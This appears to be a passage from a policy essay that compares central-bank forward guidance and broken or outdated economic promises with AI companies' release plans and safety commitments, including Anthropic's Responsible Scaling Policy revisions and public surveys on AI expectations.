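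Steady releases probably contributed to that impression. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, OpenAI released the reasoning models o1 and o3. GPT-5 was a modest improvement on o3, which was a few months old, but a large one on GPT-4. If OpenAI had released nothing in between, GPT-5 would have looked like a leap. If each model scores 10 percent higher than the last on some measure, no single release looks dramatic, but after seven releases the score has almost doubled. A company could make the cumulative gain easier to see by comparing each new model with the best one from two years earlier as well as with its predecessor.

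Improvements have also become harder for ordinary users to notice. In 2022, almost anyone could see that ChatGPT was something new. But a person who asks a chatbot for recipes will notice little difference in a model that is much better at mathematics, because the recipes were already good.

Progress didn't slow down. OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem thirteen months after GPT-5 came out, as Live Science reported, and Understanding AI reported the proof of the Riemann hypothesis two months later. In June 2026, ten months after GPT-5's launch, the US government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. If the disappointment made Washington complacent, the effect wore off within a year or was too weak to prevent that request. It is much harder to know what officials would have done in the meantime without it, because nobody records the preparations that governments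 and companies put off, whereas economists can measure how much investors borrowed in 1993.

GPT-5 is also an imperfect test of whether smooth change dulls attention. People were reacting to a launch that fell short of their expectations, which can also happen when a company rarely releases models. Complacency like that seen in 2004 would build up less visibly, over many releases that went roughly as expected.

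### Or do releases keep people alert?

A series of releases may instead keep concern alive, because each one reminds people that AI is advancing. The history of the policy debate offers some support for this. Many national AI strategies and international discussions began after ChatGPT alerted governments to the technology. The same Transformer article argued that the conversation about regulation would have been vastly different without GPT-4, o1 and o3. By 2026 the US had an executive order giving federal agencies early access to the most capable models if developers agreed, and OpenAI itself was calling for limits on superintelligence.

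This evidence has its own weakness, because officials had other reasons to worry. Vice President J. D. Vance, for example, has read *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress that got his attention without a model release. Opinion polls can show whether the public is worried, but worried people may still do nothing to prepare.

Each reading may be right about different people. A minister who hears about AI only when a famous product comes out may relax after a dull launch. A security team that tests every model may become more alarmed by the same release, because it finds that the model can now complete nine of the ten stages of a bank robbery. Researchers should therefore compare what particular groups do with how dangerous the models have become.

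| What to measure | If steady releases dull attention | If they keep people alert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time that outside testers spend on each new model | Falls after a run of harmless releases, even as capability rises | Rises with capability |
| Access that firms give AI to their own systems | Grows faster than their checks on it | Grows only as their checks improve |
| Official preparation after a disappointing launch | Stops, and resumes only after a shock | Continues at about the same pace |
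| Reaction to a sudden jump in capability | Strongest after a long calm | No stronger after a long calm |

None of these measures is decisive alone. For instance, testers might spend less time on each model because they have better tools, in which case their calm would be justified. A drop in testing time would be stronger evidence of complacency if testers also began to miss dangers they used to catch.

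Researchers could also adapt Engstrom's method to forecasts of AI capabilities, comparing those made shortly after each major release with what happened. If people give too much weight to the latest model, their forecasts should be too low after disappointing releases and too high after impressive ones. Sites such as Metaculus already keep dated records of such forecasts. The test would need to cover many releases, because forecasters can all be wrong at once for other reasons.

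## When announced plans are broken or kept too long

Anyone who prepares for an announced rate rise or AI release relies on whoever announced it to follow the plan. Some governments and central banks have let such people down by dropping a plan, and others by sticking to one after the facts had changed. It is hard to prevent both, because severe consequences for breaking a promise also give the people who made it a reason to keep it too long.

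### Why a good promise can be hard to keep

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained the first failure in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). One of their examples was a flood plain where ideally nobody would build houses. The government can announce that it will never protect the area, but once people live there, building a levee costs less than letting their homes flood. Economists call this a time-consistency problem, meaning that the best plan to announce today is not the best one to carry out later, even if nothing unexpected happens.

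Suppose 100 households could each save $10,000 by building on the plain. A flood is certain and would cost each of them $50,000. A levee would cost the government $3 million.

| What people expect | What they do | What the government does | Total gain or loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No levee | Stay away | Nothing | $0 |
| A levee | Build | Builds the levee | –$2 million |
| A levee | Build | Keeps its word | –$4 million |

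Once the houses are there, breaking the promise not to build a levee saves $2 million, so people have good reason to expect the government to break it. The promise can still keep people away even if they doubt it. A household saves $10,000 by building there but loses $50,000 if there is no levee, so it won't build if it thinks there is more than a one-in-five chance that the government will keep its promise.

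An AI company faces the same temptation if it promises to stop training models when they become too dangerous. The promise immediately attracts cautious employees and reassures officials. Years later, the company would already have the employees and the goodwill, and stopping would mean losing business to rivals.

Kydland and Prescott recommended making economic policy rules slow to change. They suggested, for example, that new rules should take effect only after two years, so that a government couldn't change the rules whenever they became inconvenient.

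### Three schedules and a floor

In 1978 Chile, Uruguay and Argentina each tried to bring down inflation in small, announced steps. Their governments published what a dollar would cost on future dates, with the price rising more and more slowly. They hoped businesses would slow their own price increases if they knew imports would soon stop getting more expensive. Under the schedule Argentina announced in December, the dollar would rise by about 5 percent a month at first. By late 1980 the monthly rise was down to about 1 percent.

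Argentine inflation didn't slow nearly as quickly. In 1980 prices almost doubled, while the dollar became less than a quarter more expensive. Exporters' costs were rising much faster than their earnings, and investors could see that the schedule wouldn't last. In February 1981 the government devalued the peso by 10 percent, outside the schedule, and by June it had made two much larger devaluations. Businesses that had borrowed dollars because the schedule made it look safe now owed far more in pesos.

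Chile replaced its schedule in June 1979 with a fixed rate of 39 pesos to the dollar. Inflation fell below 10 percent in 1981, but Chile had to devalue in June 1982, and its economy shrank by more than a tenth that year. Uruguay gave up its schedule that November. High interest rates abroad, as well as the broken plans, contributed to the damage in all three countries.

Each government could set its exchange rate against the dollar for a while, but it had much less control over the wages and prices that determined whether that rate made sense. Similarly, an AI company that published a release calendar could set its own dates, but it couldn't control how fast rivals advance or how soon hospitals repair their software.

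The Swiss National Bank broke a simpler promise. In September 2011 it announced that it wouldn't let the euro fall below 1.20 francs and would buy unlimited foreign currency to maintain that floor. It reaffirmed the floor on December 18, 2014. On January 12, 2015, its vice-chairman, Jean-Pierre Danthine, called the floor a cornerstone of the bank's policy, and three days later the bank dropped it. The euro fell to about one franc by the end of the day, which made Swiss goods roughly a fifth more expensive for customers in the euro area.

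The bank had expected to have to buy more and more euros, because the European Central Bank was about to start a large programme of bond purchases that would weaken the euro. But it couldn't announce in advance that the floor would end, because investors would have rushed to sell it their euros at 1.20 while they could. People therefore learned little from Danthine's reassurance, since he would have had to say the same thing whether or not the bank meant to keep the floor.

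Few promises about AI would set off a rush if their end were announced in advance. A company that intends to stop holding back its models can usually say so weeks ahead, so it has less excuse than a central bank for surprising people.

### Conditions that misfired

The Fed made the opposite mistake in 2021 by waiting too long to raise interest rates. In September 2020, with its policy rate near zero, it announced that it wouldn't raise the rate until employment had reached its maximum and inflation had risen above its 2 percent target. In *The Inflation Surge of the 2020s*, Eggertsson and Kohn (2023) argue that this guidance delayed the Fed's response to inflation.

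The trouble was partly that the 2020 guidance joined its conditions for raising rates with "and". Evans's earlier rule had joined its two conditions with "or", so high expected inflation alone would have let the Fed act. If expected inflation reached 5 percent while unemployment was still 7.5 percent, the Fed could raise its rate at once under Evans's rule, but the 2020 guidance, taken literally, required it to wait for employment to recover, however high inflation went.

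Fed officials had written the guidance with an earlier mistake in mind. They had started raising rates in December 2015, when unemployment was 5 percent, because they thought it couldn't go much lower without causing inflation. It fell to 3.7 percent by July 2019 and inflation stayed below 2 percent, which led many officials to conclude that they had acted too soon. The recovery from the pandemic was different, with large government payments to households and shortages of goods.

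Inflation began to surge in March 2021, and the Fed first raised its rate in March 2022. The Fed's guidance included an escape clause, which it never used. In December 2021 it even made the timing of the first increase depend on employment alone. Money and Banking criticized this at the time as hard to reconcile with any inflation-targeting strategy.

Eggertsson and Kohn blame the guidance for only part of the surge. Inflation rose around the world, partly because of new virus variants and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and almost nobody forecast how long it would last. They also acknowledge that their focus on the Fed's policy gives it extra weight in their account. But they think raising rates earlier would have lowered inflation somewhat and let the Fed move more gradually. Instead, the Fed raised its rate by 525 basis points in sixteen months, including four consecutive rises of 75.

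People who had planned around low rates were badly prepared for this. In a Mercatus Center interview with Eggertsson, the economist David Beckworth recalled that in March 2022 Fed officials still projected a rate of barely 3 percent over the next few years. He linked that error to the trouble in 2023 at some US banks that had left themselves exposed to rising rates.

In August 2013 the Bank of England announced that it wouldn't consider raising its rate until unemployment, then 7.8 percent, had fallen to 7 percent, unless inflation or financial stability became a concern. Its forecasts implied that this would take about three years, but unemployment fell below 7 percent within months. Wages and productivity were still weak, so the bank saw no need for higher rates. It replaced the threshold with a broader description of the economy in February 2014 and didn't raise its rate until November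 2017. This broke no promise, because the bank had said only that it would reconsider its rate at 7 percent. But a business that used the threshold as a timetable would have wrongly expected a rise around 2016, and then in 2014.

### Australia's "2024"

In Australia, many people took the central bank's forecast as a promise. In November 2020 the Reserve Bank of Australia promised not to raise its policy rate until inflation was sustainably between 2 and 3 percent. It also said it didn't expect to raise the rate for at least three years, and from February 2021 it gave the date as "2024 at the earliest". The bank was also holding the yield on a government bond due in April 2024 at 0.1 percent, which made the date look firmer. When inflation rose, the bank dropped the bond target in November 2021 and raised its policy rate in May 2022.

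Later that year the Reserve Bank of Australia published two reviews of what had gone wrong. In the first, it called its exit from the bond target "disorderly", according to Garaca Djurdjevic (2022), *RBA admits handling of the yield curve caused ‘reputational damage’*. In the second, *Review of the RBA’s Approach to Forward Guidance*, it conceded that it could have done more to emphasize that the date was conditional. News reports had focused on the date, and few people understood the conditions. Many saw the rate rise in May as a broken promise, which did "considerable reputational damage" to the bank, as Banking Day's *RBA admits muddied rates messaging during pandemic* reported.

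Some of those people had taken out large mortgages. The average new mortgage reached a record $618,000 in January 2022, 23 percent more than two years earlier, according to MPA's *RBA admits faulty rate guidance seen as "broken promise"*. On a variable-rate loan of that size, each percentage-point rise in rates adds about $6,200 a year in interest. Low rates would have encouraged borrowing even without the guidance, so the guidance can account for only part of the increase.

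The guidance may also have made the bank's forecasts worse. A separate review, quoted in InvestorDaily's *Certain choices and judgements made RBA more likely to misjudge inflation*, found that the bank may have been less willing to raise its inflation forecasts because it might then have had to change its guidance. A company that promises to stop when its own tests show danger has a similar reason to avoid finding danger.

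### Which designs lasted best

In March 2020, New Zealand's central bank made a strong but short-term promise to hold its interest rate at 0.25 percent for at least a year. It kept the promise, then switched to guidance based on economic conditions.

The Bank of Canada set a condition for raising its rate and presented the date as its current projection. In October 2020 it expected the condition to be met in 2023, and in April 2021 it moved this to the second half of 2022. It raised its rate in March 2022, earlier than either projection, but borrowers had known for almost a year that the date could move. The Australian bank found it much harder to change its date because doing so would have undermined its bond target.

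These cases support making promises that expire soon, revising dates openly, and setting conditions that allow an early exit if the opposite danger appears. The Australian bank decided that its guidance should normally be general, flexible and focused on the short term. In a Hoover Institution discussion, the moderator similarly argued that the Fed should describe how it will react to events instead of making unconditional promises about its interest rate.

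But these designs last partly because they promise less. The Australian bank thinks its stronger guidance lowered borrowing costs early in the pandemic, and it hasn't ruled out using it again. A one-year promise would also be of limited help to a hospital that needs three years to replace its records system.

### Anthropic rewrites its policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, listed dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic committed to pause if a model was about to reach the next capability level before those safeguards were ready. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared twelve such policies. Eight included conditions for halting development, nine included conditions for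 halting deployment, and all twelve provided for changes to the policy itself.

A company breaches a promise if it acts against it while it is still in force. If the company openly changes the promise first, that is an update, though it can hurt people who relied on the promise as much as a breach would. If people thought they heard a promise the company never made, that is a misunderstanding. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lets readers sort the main changes into these categories.

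| Date | Change | Kind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2024 | Allowed six months of improvements to a model between full assessments, instead of three | Update that loosened a rule |
| March 2025 | Dropped the commitment to define tests for the next safety level in advance | Update that withdrew a promise |
| May 2025 | Stopped requiring protection against sophisticated insiders at the third safety level | Update that loosened a rule |
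| February 2026 | Dropped the commitment to pause | Update, though many call it a breach |
| April 2026 | Stated that Anthropic might still pause where the policy didn't require it; later gave its oversight trust the power to request outside reviews | Updates that clarified or tightened the policy |
| July 2026 | Required Anthropic to share unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance | Update that loosened a rule |

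Anthropic gave reasons for these changes. In May 2025, for example, it argued that the few employees who could steal a model added little to the risks that the third level covered. But it made that change in the same month that it first put the third level's safeguards into effect. If Kydland and Prescott are right, promises should weaken at about the time they become hard to keep.

The largest change came on February 24, 2026. Anthropic argued that the level of danger depends on every developer, so if it paused alone, less careful companies would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. A board member preferred flexibility to "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor's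 *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

In explaining the new version, Anthropic (2026) also described practical problems. The thresholds were much vaguer than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. Anthropic also doubted that any company could achieve the security needed at the highest levels without government help.

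People disagree about how firm the original promise was. Williams and Freund point out that a footnote had always allowed exceptions. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version extended it to any rival about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Yet Anthropic let people believe that the promise was binding. A commenter in the online discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that employees had never described the promise as depending on what other companies did. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz says that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments.

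This counted as an update under the policy's own rules. Anthropic published the new version, kept its existing safeguards, and said it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it paused while others continued. But the promise to pause was valuable in 2023 because everyone could foresee that competition would one day give the company a strong reason not to pause. Withdrawing the promise in 2026 for that reason damages the company's credibility much as a breach would.

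Williams and Freund nevertheless came to see the change more favourably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they think it better for a company to admit its limits than to leave in place a promise it won't honour. The old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. The Australian bank had a similar incentive not to raise its inflation forecasts.

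The change soon mattered for one of the new policy's thresholds, a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due to AI doing the research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluation group METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed this threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of the required 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking the models hadn't crossed the threshold.

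On November 10, Anthropic stated in a share-sale filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Under a similar threshold in the old policy, Anthropic would probably have had to put much stronger safeguards in place, pause, or use its escape clause, but it had withdrawn that requirement less than nine months earlier. The current policy instead calls for measures such as recording all critical AI development and using AI to check the records for security threats.

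### What replaced the promise

Some of Anthropic's new commitments depend on its competitors. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead in building a highly capable model, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level have strong safeguards, it will delay until it matches them. These promises should be easier to keep, because they apply only when keeping them wouldn't put Anthropic behind a less careful rival. But Anthropic admits that it often won't know whether either condition is met, and outsiders will know even less.

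Anthropic also publishes goals that it doesn't treat as binding. In February 2026 it set a goal of becoming at least as good as the outsiders it pays at finding ways around its safeguards. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met this goal on October 6, almost three months before the target date. This is some evidence that a public goal can work even if it isn't binding, though Anthropic judged the result itself and had chosen a goal it thought it could probably reach.

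Anthropic could make its remaining promises more reliable by adopting the delay Kydland and Prescott proposed. A new version of the policy can take effect the day the company publishes it. If changes that weaken the policy took effect only after six months, people who had relied on the old version would have time to respond. Emergencies would need an exception, and someone outside the company should decide when it applies.

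OpenAI announced its exception for rivals in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. Before using it, OpenAI would confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. This was a fairly good update because people learned about the exception before OpenAI needed it.

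Such clauses can still weaken one another. If three careful companies each reserve the right to relax their safeguards when a rival does, a fourth can give all three an excuse to do so by releasing one unsafe model.

### The promise not to advance the frontier

Critics have also accused Anthropic of breaking a promise that nobody can find in writing. When it released Claude 3 in March 2024, it advertised better test results than any rival's. This surprised some people in the AI safety community, who believed Anthropic had promised not to release models that advanced the frontier, meaning the highest level of capability any company had reached.

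There is little written evidence that Anthropic made a commitment about releases. It had published an essay saying it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities, but that is less than a promise. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and the writer Gwern Branwen both got the impression from conversations with Amodei that there was such a commitment. Other people reported hearing much the same from employees.

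This looks like a misunderstanding, since no one has produced a clear commitment that Anthropic broke. Still, when so many people misunderstand a company in the same way, the company is probably partly to blame. Anthropic also stood to benefit if that impression led cautious people to work there or give it money. It could have corrected the impression before the release by saying plainly which of its statements were promises.

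### Calls for a brake in June 2026

Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing AI development, but in June 2026 many news outlets reported that it was urging a global pause. Jack Clark, one of its founders, said "You want the option to be able to take your foot off the gas", as quoted in The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers*. When CNN asked him whether the industry should slow down, he replied that Anthropic would keep building the technology.

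A few days later OpenAI proposed an international body that could "slow frontier development if necessary", and some people also read this as a call to slow down. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were worried about AI systems that could design their successors with little human help, which OpenAI predicted would arrive by March 2028. Neither company promised to slow down on its own, so a hospital that expected more time to prepare because of the headlines would have been mistaken. Anthropic promised to organize discussions with policymakers, researchers and other companies about coordination, and to publish the results.

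Both companies had just filed preliminary applications to sell shares to the public. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, told the news agency AFP that the talk of a slowdown looked like "pre-IPO marketing", meant to calm a public backlash before the initial public offerings. David Sacks had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to bring about regulation that would hold back its competitors.

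The timing supports Marcus, and so does how little the statements committed anyone to do. Anthropic supported a pause only if no competitor would use it to get ahead, a condition that almost nobody expected the industry to meet soon. Its October share-sale filing also had a different emphasis. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company told investors that its business would lose to rivals if it didn't achieve the self-improvement it had warned about, and made clear that it wouldn't slow down alone.

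OpenAI, however, had been calling since 2023 for an international authority that could limit the growth of AI capabilities, long before it planned to sell shares. Amodei has defended Anthropic's record more generally, writing that the company has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

Anthropic's behaviour after the sale is better evidence than either side's arguments. Its shares began trading on November 19, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Eleven days later the company announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models, Eadicicco reported, and Rojas reported that it had also delayed pretraining its next one. It did this even though it had told investors in October that it wouldn't slow down alone. If it had talked about slowing down only to sell shares, it would have had little reason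 to follow through after the sale. The two steps don't prove that its motives were pure, since it still had lawmakers and an uneasy public to impress, but they are harder to dismiss than a statement that required no sacrifice.

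## Whether the public hears the signal

Most households never hear the announcements that move bond prices within minutes. In 2018 economists asked 25,000 Americans what inflation rate the Fed was trying to achieve over the long run. Fewer than 20 percent got it right, according to a policy note by Weber (2023), although the Fed had publicly adopted its 2 percent target six years earlier. If AI companies' plans reach the public no better, gradual release will mostly give notice to investors, officials and large companies. Families, schools and small firms, few of which have staff to read release policies, also have to adapt.

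### Telling people directly

People do respond when they are given the information directly. *Monetary Policy Communications and Their Effects on Household Inflation Expectations* (Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Weber, 2022) reports a randomized trial with nearly 20,000 Americans from a market-research panel. The researchers asked each person what inflation rate they expected, gave most of them one of eight pieces of information, and then asked again. Some people learned the recent inflation rate, the Fed's target or its forecast (Coibion, 2025, slides). Others read the Fed's latest statement or a news article about its meeting. A control group got no information, to show how much answers would change anyway, since the two questions were worded differently.

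Reading the Fed's whole statement changed expectations by about as much, on average, as simply learning its inflation target. News articles had half the effect. A simple way to picture what people did is

new expectation = (1 − w) × old expectation + w × figure in the message

where w is the weight they give the message. Suppose a woman expects inflation of 5 percent, reads that the Fed is aiming for 2, and gives this a weight of 0.6. Her new expectation is 3.2 percent, a fall of 1.8 points. A news article with half the effect would lower it to 4.1. Someone who already expected 2 percent wouldn't change her answer at all, so a message like this does most for people who knew least beforehand.

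The information seems to have affected behavior as well as survey answers. In a working-paper version of the study, Coibion and colleagues reported that the changes in expectations later affected household spending.

But the researchers made sure that people saw the messages, which a central bank can't do. Outside an experiment, the average effect is roughly

average effect = share of people who see the message × effect on those who see it

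If the message lowers readers' expectations by 1.8 points and one household in twenty reads it, the average across all households falls by only 0.09 points. Better wording can increase the share of households that read the message but does little to increase its effect on those that do.

Households also pay little attention to the distant future. *Forward Guidance and Household Expectations*, by Coibion, Georgarakos and colleagues, reports a similar experiment with more than 25,000 people and 22 different messages. Information about this year's and next year's interest rates strongly affected expectations, but information about later years had no additional effect. The published version (2023) compares the messages somewhat differently, but it also finds that information about future rates worked much like information about current ones. The working paper suggests that people have limited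 capacity to collect and process information. This is one more reason promises about distant interest rates do less than standard models imply.

AI companies often talk about dates several years away. When OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that it expected significant AI discoveries from 2028, most families would probably have done nothing even if they had read it. They might respond to a simpler warning about something sooner, such as "From next month, anyone will be able to use AI to break into computers running the old version of this program, so install the update now."

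### The strategy few people noticed

In August 2020 the Fed adopted a strategy that depended partly on the public understanding it. Until then, it had aimed for 2 percent inflation regardless of past inflation. Under the new strategy, called average inflation targeting, it would aim for slightly more than 2 percent after a period below 2. Five years at 1.5 percent might be followed by five years at 2.5, though the Fed didn't commit to any such formula. Inflation had been low for years, so people who understood the change should have expected slightly higher inflation in future.

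*Average Inflation Targeting and Household Expectations* (Coibion, Gorodnichenko and colleagues, 2020) compares US households' answers to a daily survey from just before and just after the Fed's announcement. Slightly more people said they had heard news about monetary policy after it, but the increase faded within a few days. Those who had heard the news were no better than anyone else at identifying the new strategy, and their expectations were no different. Coibion and colleagues reported that a year later, most households still didn't know about the change or what it implied.

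News of the Fed's new strategy reached few people, and even those who read an explanation of it didn't draw the conclusion the Fed wanted. The researchers explained the new strategy to some randomly chosen households and the traditional one to others, and expectations changed in the same way in both groups. Readers may have noticed the familiar 2 percent figure and ignored the rest.

In a more encouraging experiment, *Would Households Understand Average Inflation Targeting?* found that people who learned about a strategy like the Fed's did raise their inflation expectations. When they also got information about near-term inflation, they revised the path they expected in the way central banks intended, especially if they trusted the European Central Bank. The two experiments' results conflict on whether ordinary people can understand such a strategy, and neither gives much reason to think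 people will hear about it unprompted.

*Central Bank Communication with the General Public* (Blinder, Ehrmann and colleagues, 2024) reviews the growing research on this problem. It reports "some promise" in informing the public better but "many challenges along the way", and describes ordinary people as a harder audience than experts. The best evidence for simple messages is that telling people one figure, the inflation target, worked as well as giving them a full Fed statement. The failure of average inflation targeting suggests that simple messages have a limit, because some policies can't be reduced to one figure.

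Households can respond to the Fed's signals without following them, because the signals affect mortgage rates. A family that has never heard of forward guidance may be unable to afford the house it wanted when those rates rise. Few prices respond to signals about AI in this way. An insurer might charge a dental practice more until the practice updates its computers, but otherwise the prospect of AI being better at hacking next year won't raise the practice's bills today.

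### Learning by using AI

OpenAI's argument for releasing products relies less on announcements than central banking does. When Altman defended the release of ChatGPT, he expected people to learn about AI by trying it. A person doesn't have to understand a company's strategy to notice that a chatbot can now do part of her job.

Enough people use AI that the public could hear the signal. In a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults, the Pew Research Center (2026) found that 38 percent of employed Americans used chatbots for tasks at work. Nordqvist (2026), in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI at work*, reports 45.2 percent for May from the GenAI Adoption Tracker, up from 40.7 percent the previous November. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives 53 percent for August, but it counts anyone who uses AI at work at least a few times a year. Only 32 percent of employees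 used it at least a few times a week, including 16 percent who used it daily.

Users still have limited experience with AI. The tracker estimated that generative AI accounted for 6.3 percent of all work hours in May. If users and non-users work equally long hours, that comes to about five and a half hours of a user's 40-hour week, and the estimated time savings come to about two hours. That should be enough to learn what AI does well on a few familiar tasks. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent users say they spend less time searching and writing, while most notice no change in collaboration or mental effort. Someone with that experience could reasonably think of AI as a better search engine that also drafts emails.

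Many people are also learning about AI from weaker models than the best available. YouGov found that 81 percent of American AI users used free or basic versions, while 8 percent had their own premium subscription and 12 percent had access through an employer. Free versions sometimes include a strong model for a limited number of questions, so we can't tell from these figures exactly what people have tried. But they suggest that few people regularly give the strongest models difficult work. Three surveys by the research group Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos in March and April 2026 found that between 3 and 4.4 percent of US adults had used Claude in the past week. In another of their surveys, half of adults had used some AI tool in the past week.

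An ordinary user may therefore be two steps behind the newest systems. The free model may be weaker than the best public model, which is itself behind the models companies use internally. Releasing models more often would do little to narrow either gap. A company could narrow the first by occasionally giving everyone a free week with its best public model, though that would be expensive and some people would misuse it.

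### The present and the trend

In August 2026 Anthropic surveyed 10,980 US adults and 1,334 of its own employees about what AI could do and what it would soon be able to do (Park, 2026, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, a Korean summary of the results). The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do but disagreed about what would come next (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026, *The AI expectations gap*).

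| Question | US public | Anthropic staff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of their own working time that AI will be able to cover by 2030 | 28% | 75% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of their current work by 2030 | 5% | Over half |
| A task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI (among people who use it at work) | 26% | 59% |

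The 28 percent and 5 percent figures are for employed US adults. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Sacher and colleagues therefore don't think the groups have different theories of the labour market. According to Park, they think the difference comes from people's experience of AI.

A possible reason is that using a product teaches people how good it is now but not how fast it is improving. Suppose a teacher tries a chatbot for the first time and finds it can do 20 percent of her work. She can't tell whether it could have done as much two years ago. A colleague who tried earlier versions may remember 5 and then 10 percent, and so expect 40 percent before long. Anthropic's employees have seen many models in a row, including some before release, so they have a longer trend to extrapolate.

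The survey can't confirm this explanation, because people who work at Anthropic differ from the public in many other ways. Most of them probably expected rapid progress before they joined, and the company's success depends on it. Much of their work is also unusually well suited to AI. The public results come from an opt-in online panel and exclude people who answered "don't know", between 12 and 21 percent depending on the question. Staff could skip questions but had no "don't know" option.

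The staff's answer on Nobel-level discoveries already looks better. Three months after the survey, Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, but few results in any science are more famous.

The public may have heard some of this. When the polling firm Morning Consult asked 7,613 adults the same questions in late September, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39 to 44 percent, the largest change in any answer. OpenAI had published its Navier–Stokes solution between the two surveys. The increase is larger than chance would usually produce in samples of this size, but other news could have caused it, and one early change doesn't show whether the effect lasts. If people were responding to the solution, many of them learned from reading about something they couldn't have tried themselves.

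The public wasn't dismissing AI before that either. Sacher and colleagues used each person's answers to calculate how fast the US economy would be growing in 2030 if that person was right. The median was 5.4 percent for the public, about twice the usual rate, and 17.1 percent for staff. Few members of the public would probably have named a figure as high as theirs if asked directly. They seem to expect large changes without having worked out the combined effect on growth.

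### Worried, informed and prepared

Polls show that Americans are worried about AI. In a late September 2026 poll of 2,140 randomly chosen adults, 64 percent said AI was developing too quickly and 8 percent said too slowly, according to *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). Among Democrats, 76 percent said too quickly, as did 54 percent of Republicans. An earlier Anthropic (2026) survey of nearly 52,000 Americans found that job loss was the most common fear about AI in every state. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that in October an index of public feeling about AI stood at 42 out of 100, and that people expected AI to bring economic growth without jobs.

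People can be worried about AI without being informed about it, and they can be both worried and informed without having prepared. A dentist whose office computers hold thousands of patients' records, for example, could be in either position.

| State | What is true of the dentist | Where to find evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worried | She thinks AI is developing too fast | Opinion polls |
| Informed | She knows that AI can now find flaws in the program that stores her records | Questions about what AI can and can't do |
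| Prepared | She has installed the update, keeps a copy of the records offline and has practised restoring them | Inspections, or questions about specific actions |

The dentist can be worried for years without doing any of the things in the last row. She can also be well protected without being worried or informed, if the company that runs her computers installs updates automatically. So it may be enough for a few thousand software suppliers, banks and school authorities to hear the signal from a gradual release, since they can then protect millions of people who don't. But their protection won't help with choices that people have to make for themselves, such as which career to train for.

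None of these polls measures preparation. The closest is a Gallup finding from August 2026 that 26 percent of US employees said their employer had communicated a clear plan for bringing AI into its work. Such a plan might help a firm benefit from AI without protecting it from harm. Some employers may also have plans that their staff haven't heard about.

Public worry can still lead to preparation through politics. Eight in ten adults in Labow's poll wanted the US government to prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. But they had little faith in politicians to do it, and 39 percent trusted neither party to handle AI well.

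### Do users prepare better than non-users?

If using AI teaches people to prepare, users should be better prepared than similar people who don't use it. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) partly tests this. It found that the Claude users whose work had sped up most were also more concerned about losing jobs to AI. Axios' *The AI twilight zone* (2026) observes that most people find AI modestly useful, while many of its builders and heaviest users are alarmed. Both fit the idea that people learn from experience. But Anthropic surveyed only Claude users and asked about concern, not preparation. People whose work AI does well would have reason to worry even if they had never used it.

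Businesses may forecast better with experience. *AI Expectations and Outcomes* compared what US firms predicted about their own use of AI with what they later did. The predictions were too high at first, then too low, and recently about right. Adoption may also have become easier to predict for other reasons.

*AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* (Jones, 2026) reports that AI users were more likely to have good jobs already, so simply comparing them with non-users would be misleading. Suppose 60 of 100 office workers and 20 of 100 warehouse workers use AI, and that half the office workers and a tenth of the warehouse workers take a course to prepare for a new job, whether or not they use AI. Then 40% of users would take the course, compared with about 23% of non-users, only because more of the users work in offices.

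| | Use AI | Of these, take the course | Don't use AI | Of these, take the course |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office workers | 60 | 30 | 40 | 20 |
| Warehouse workers | 20 | 2 | 80 | 8 |
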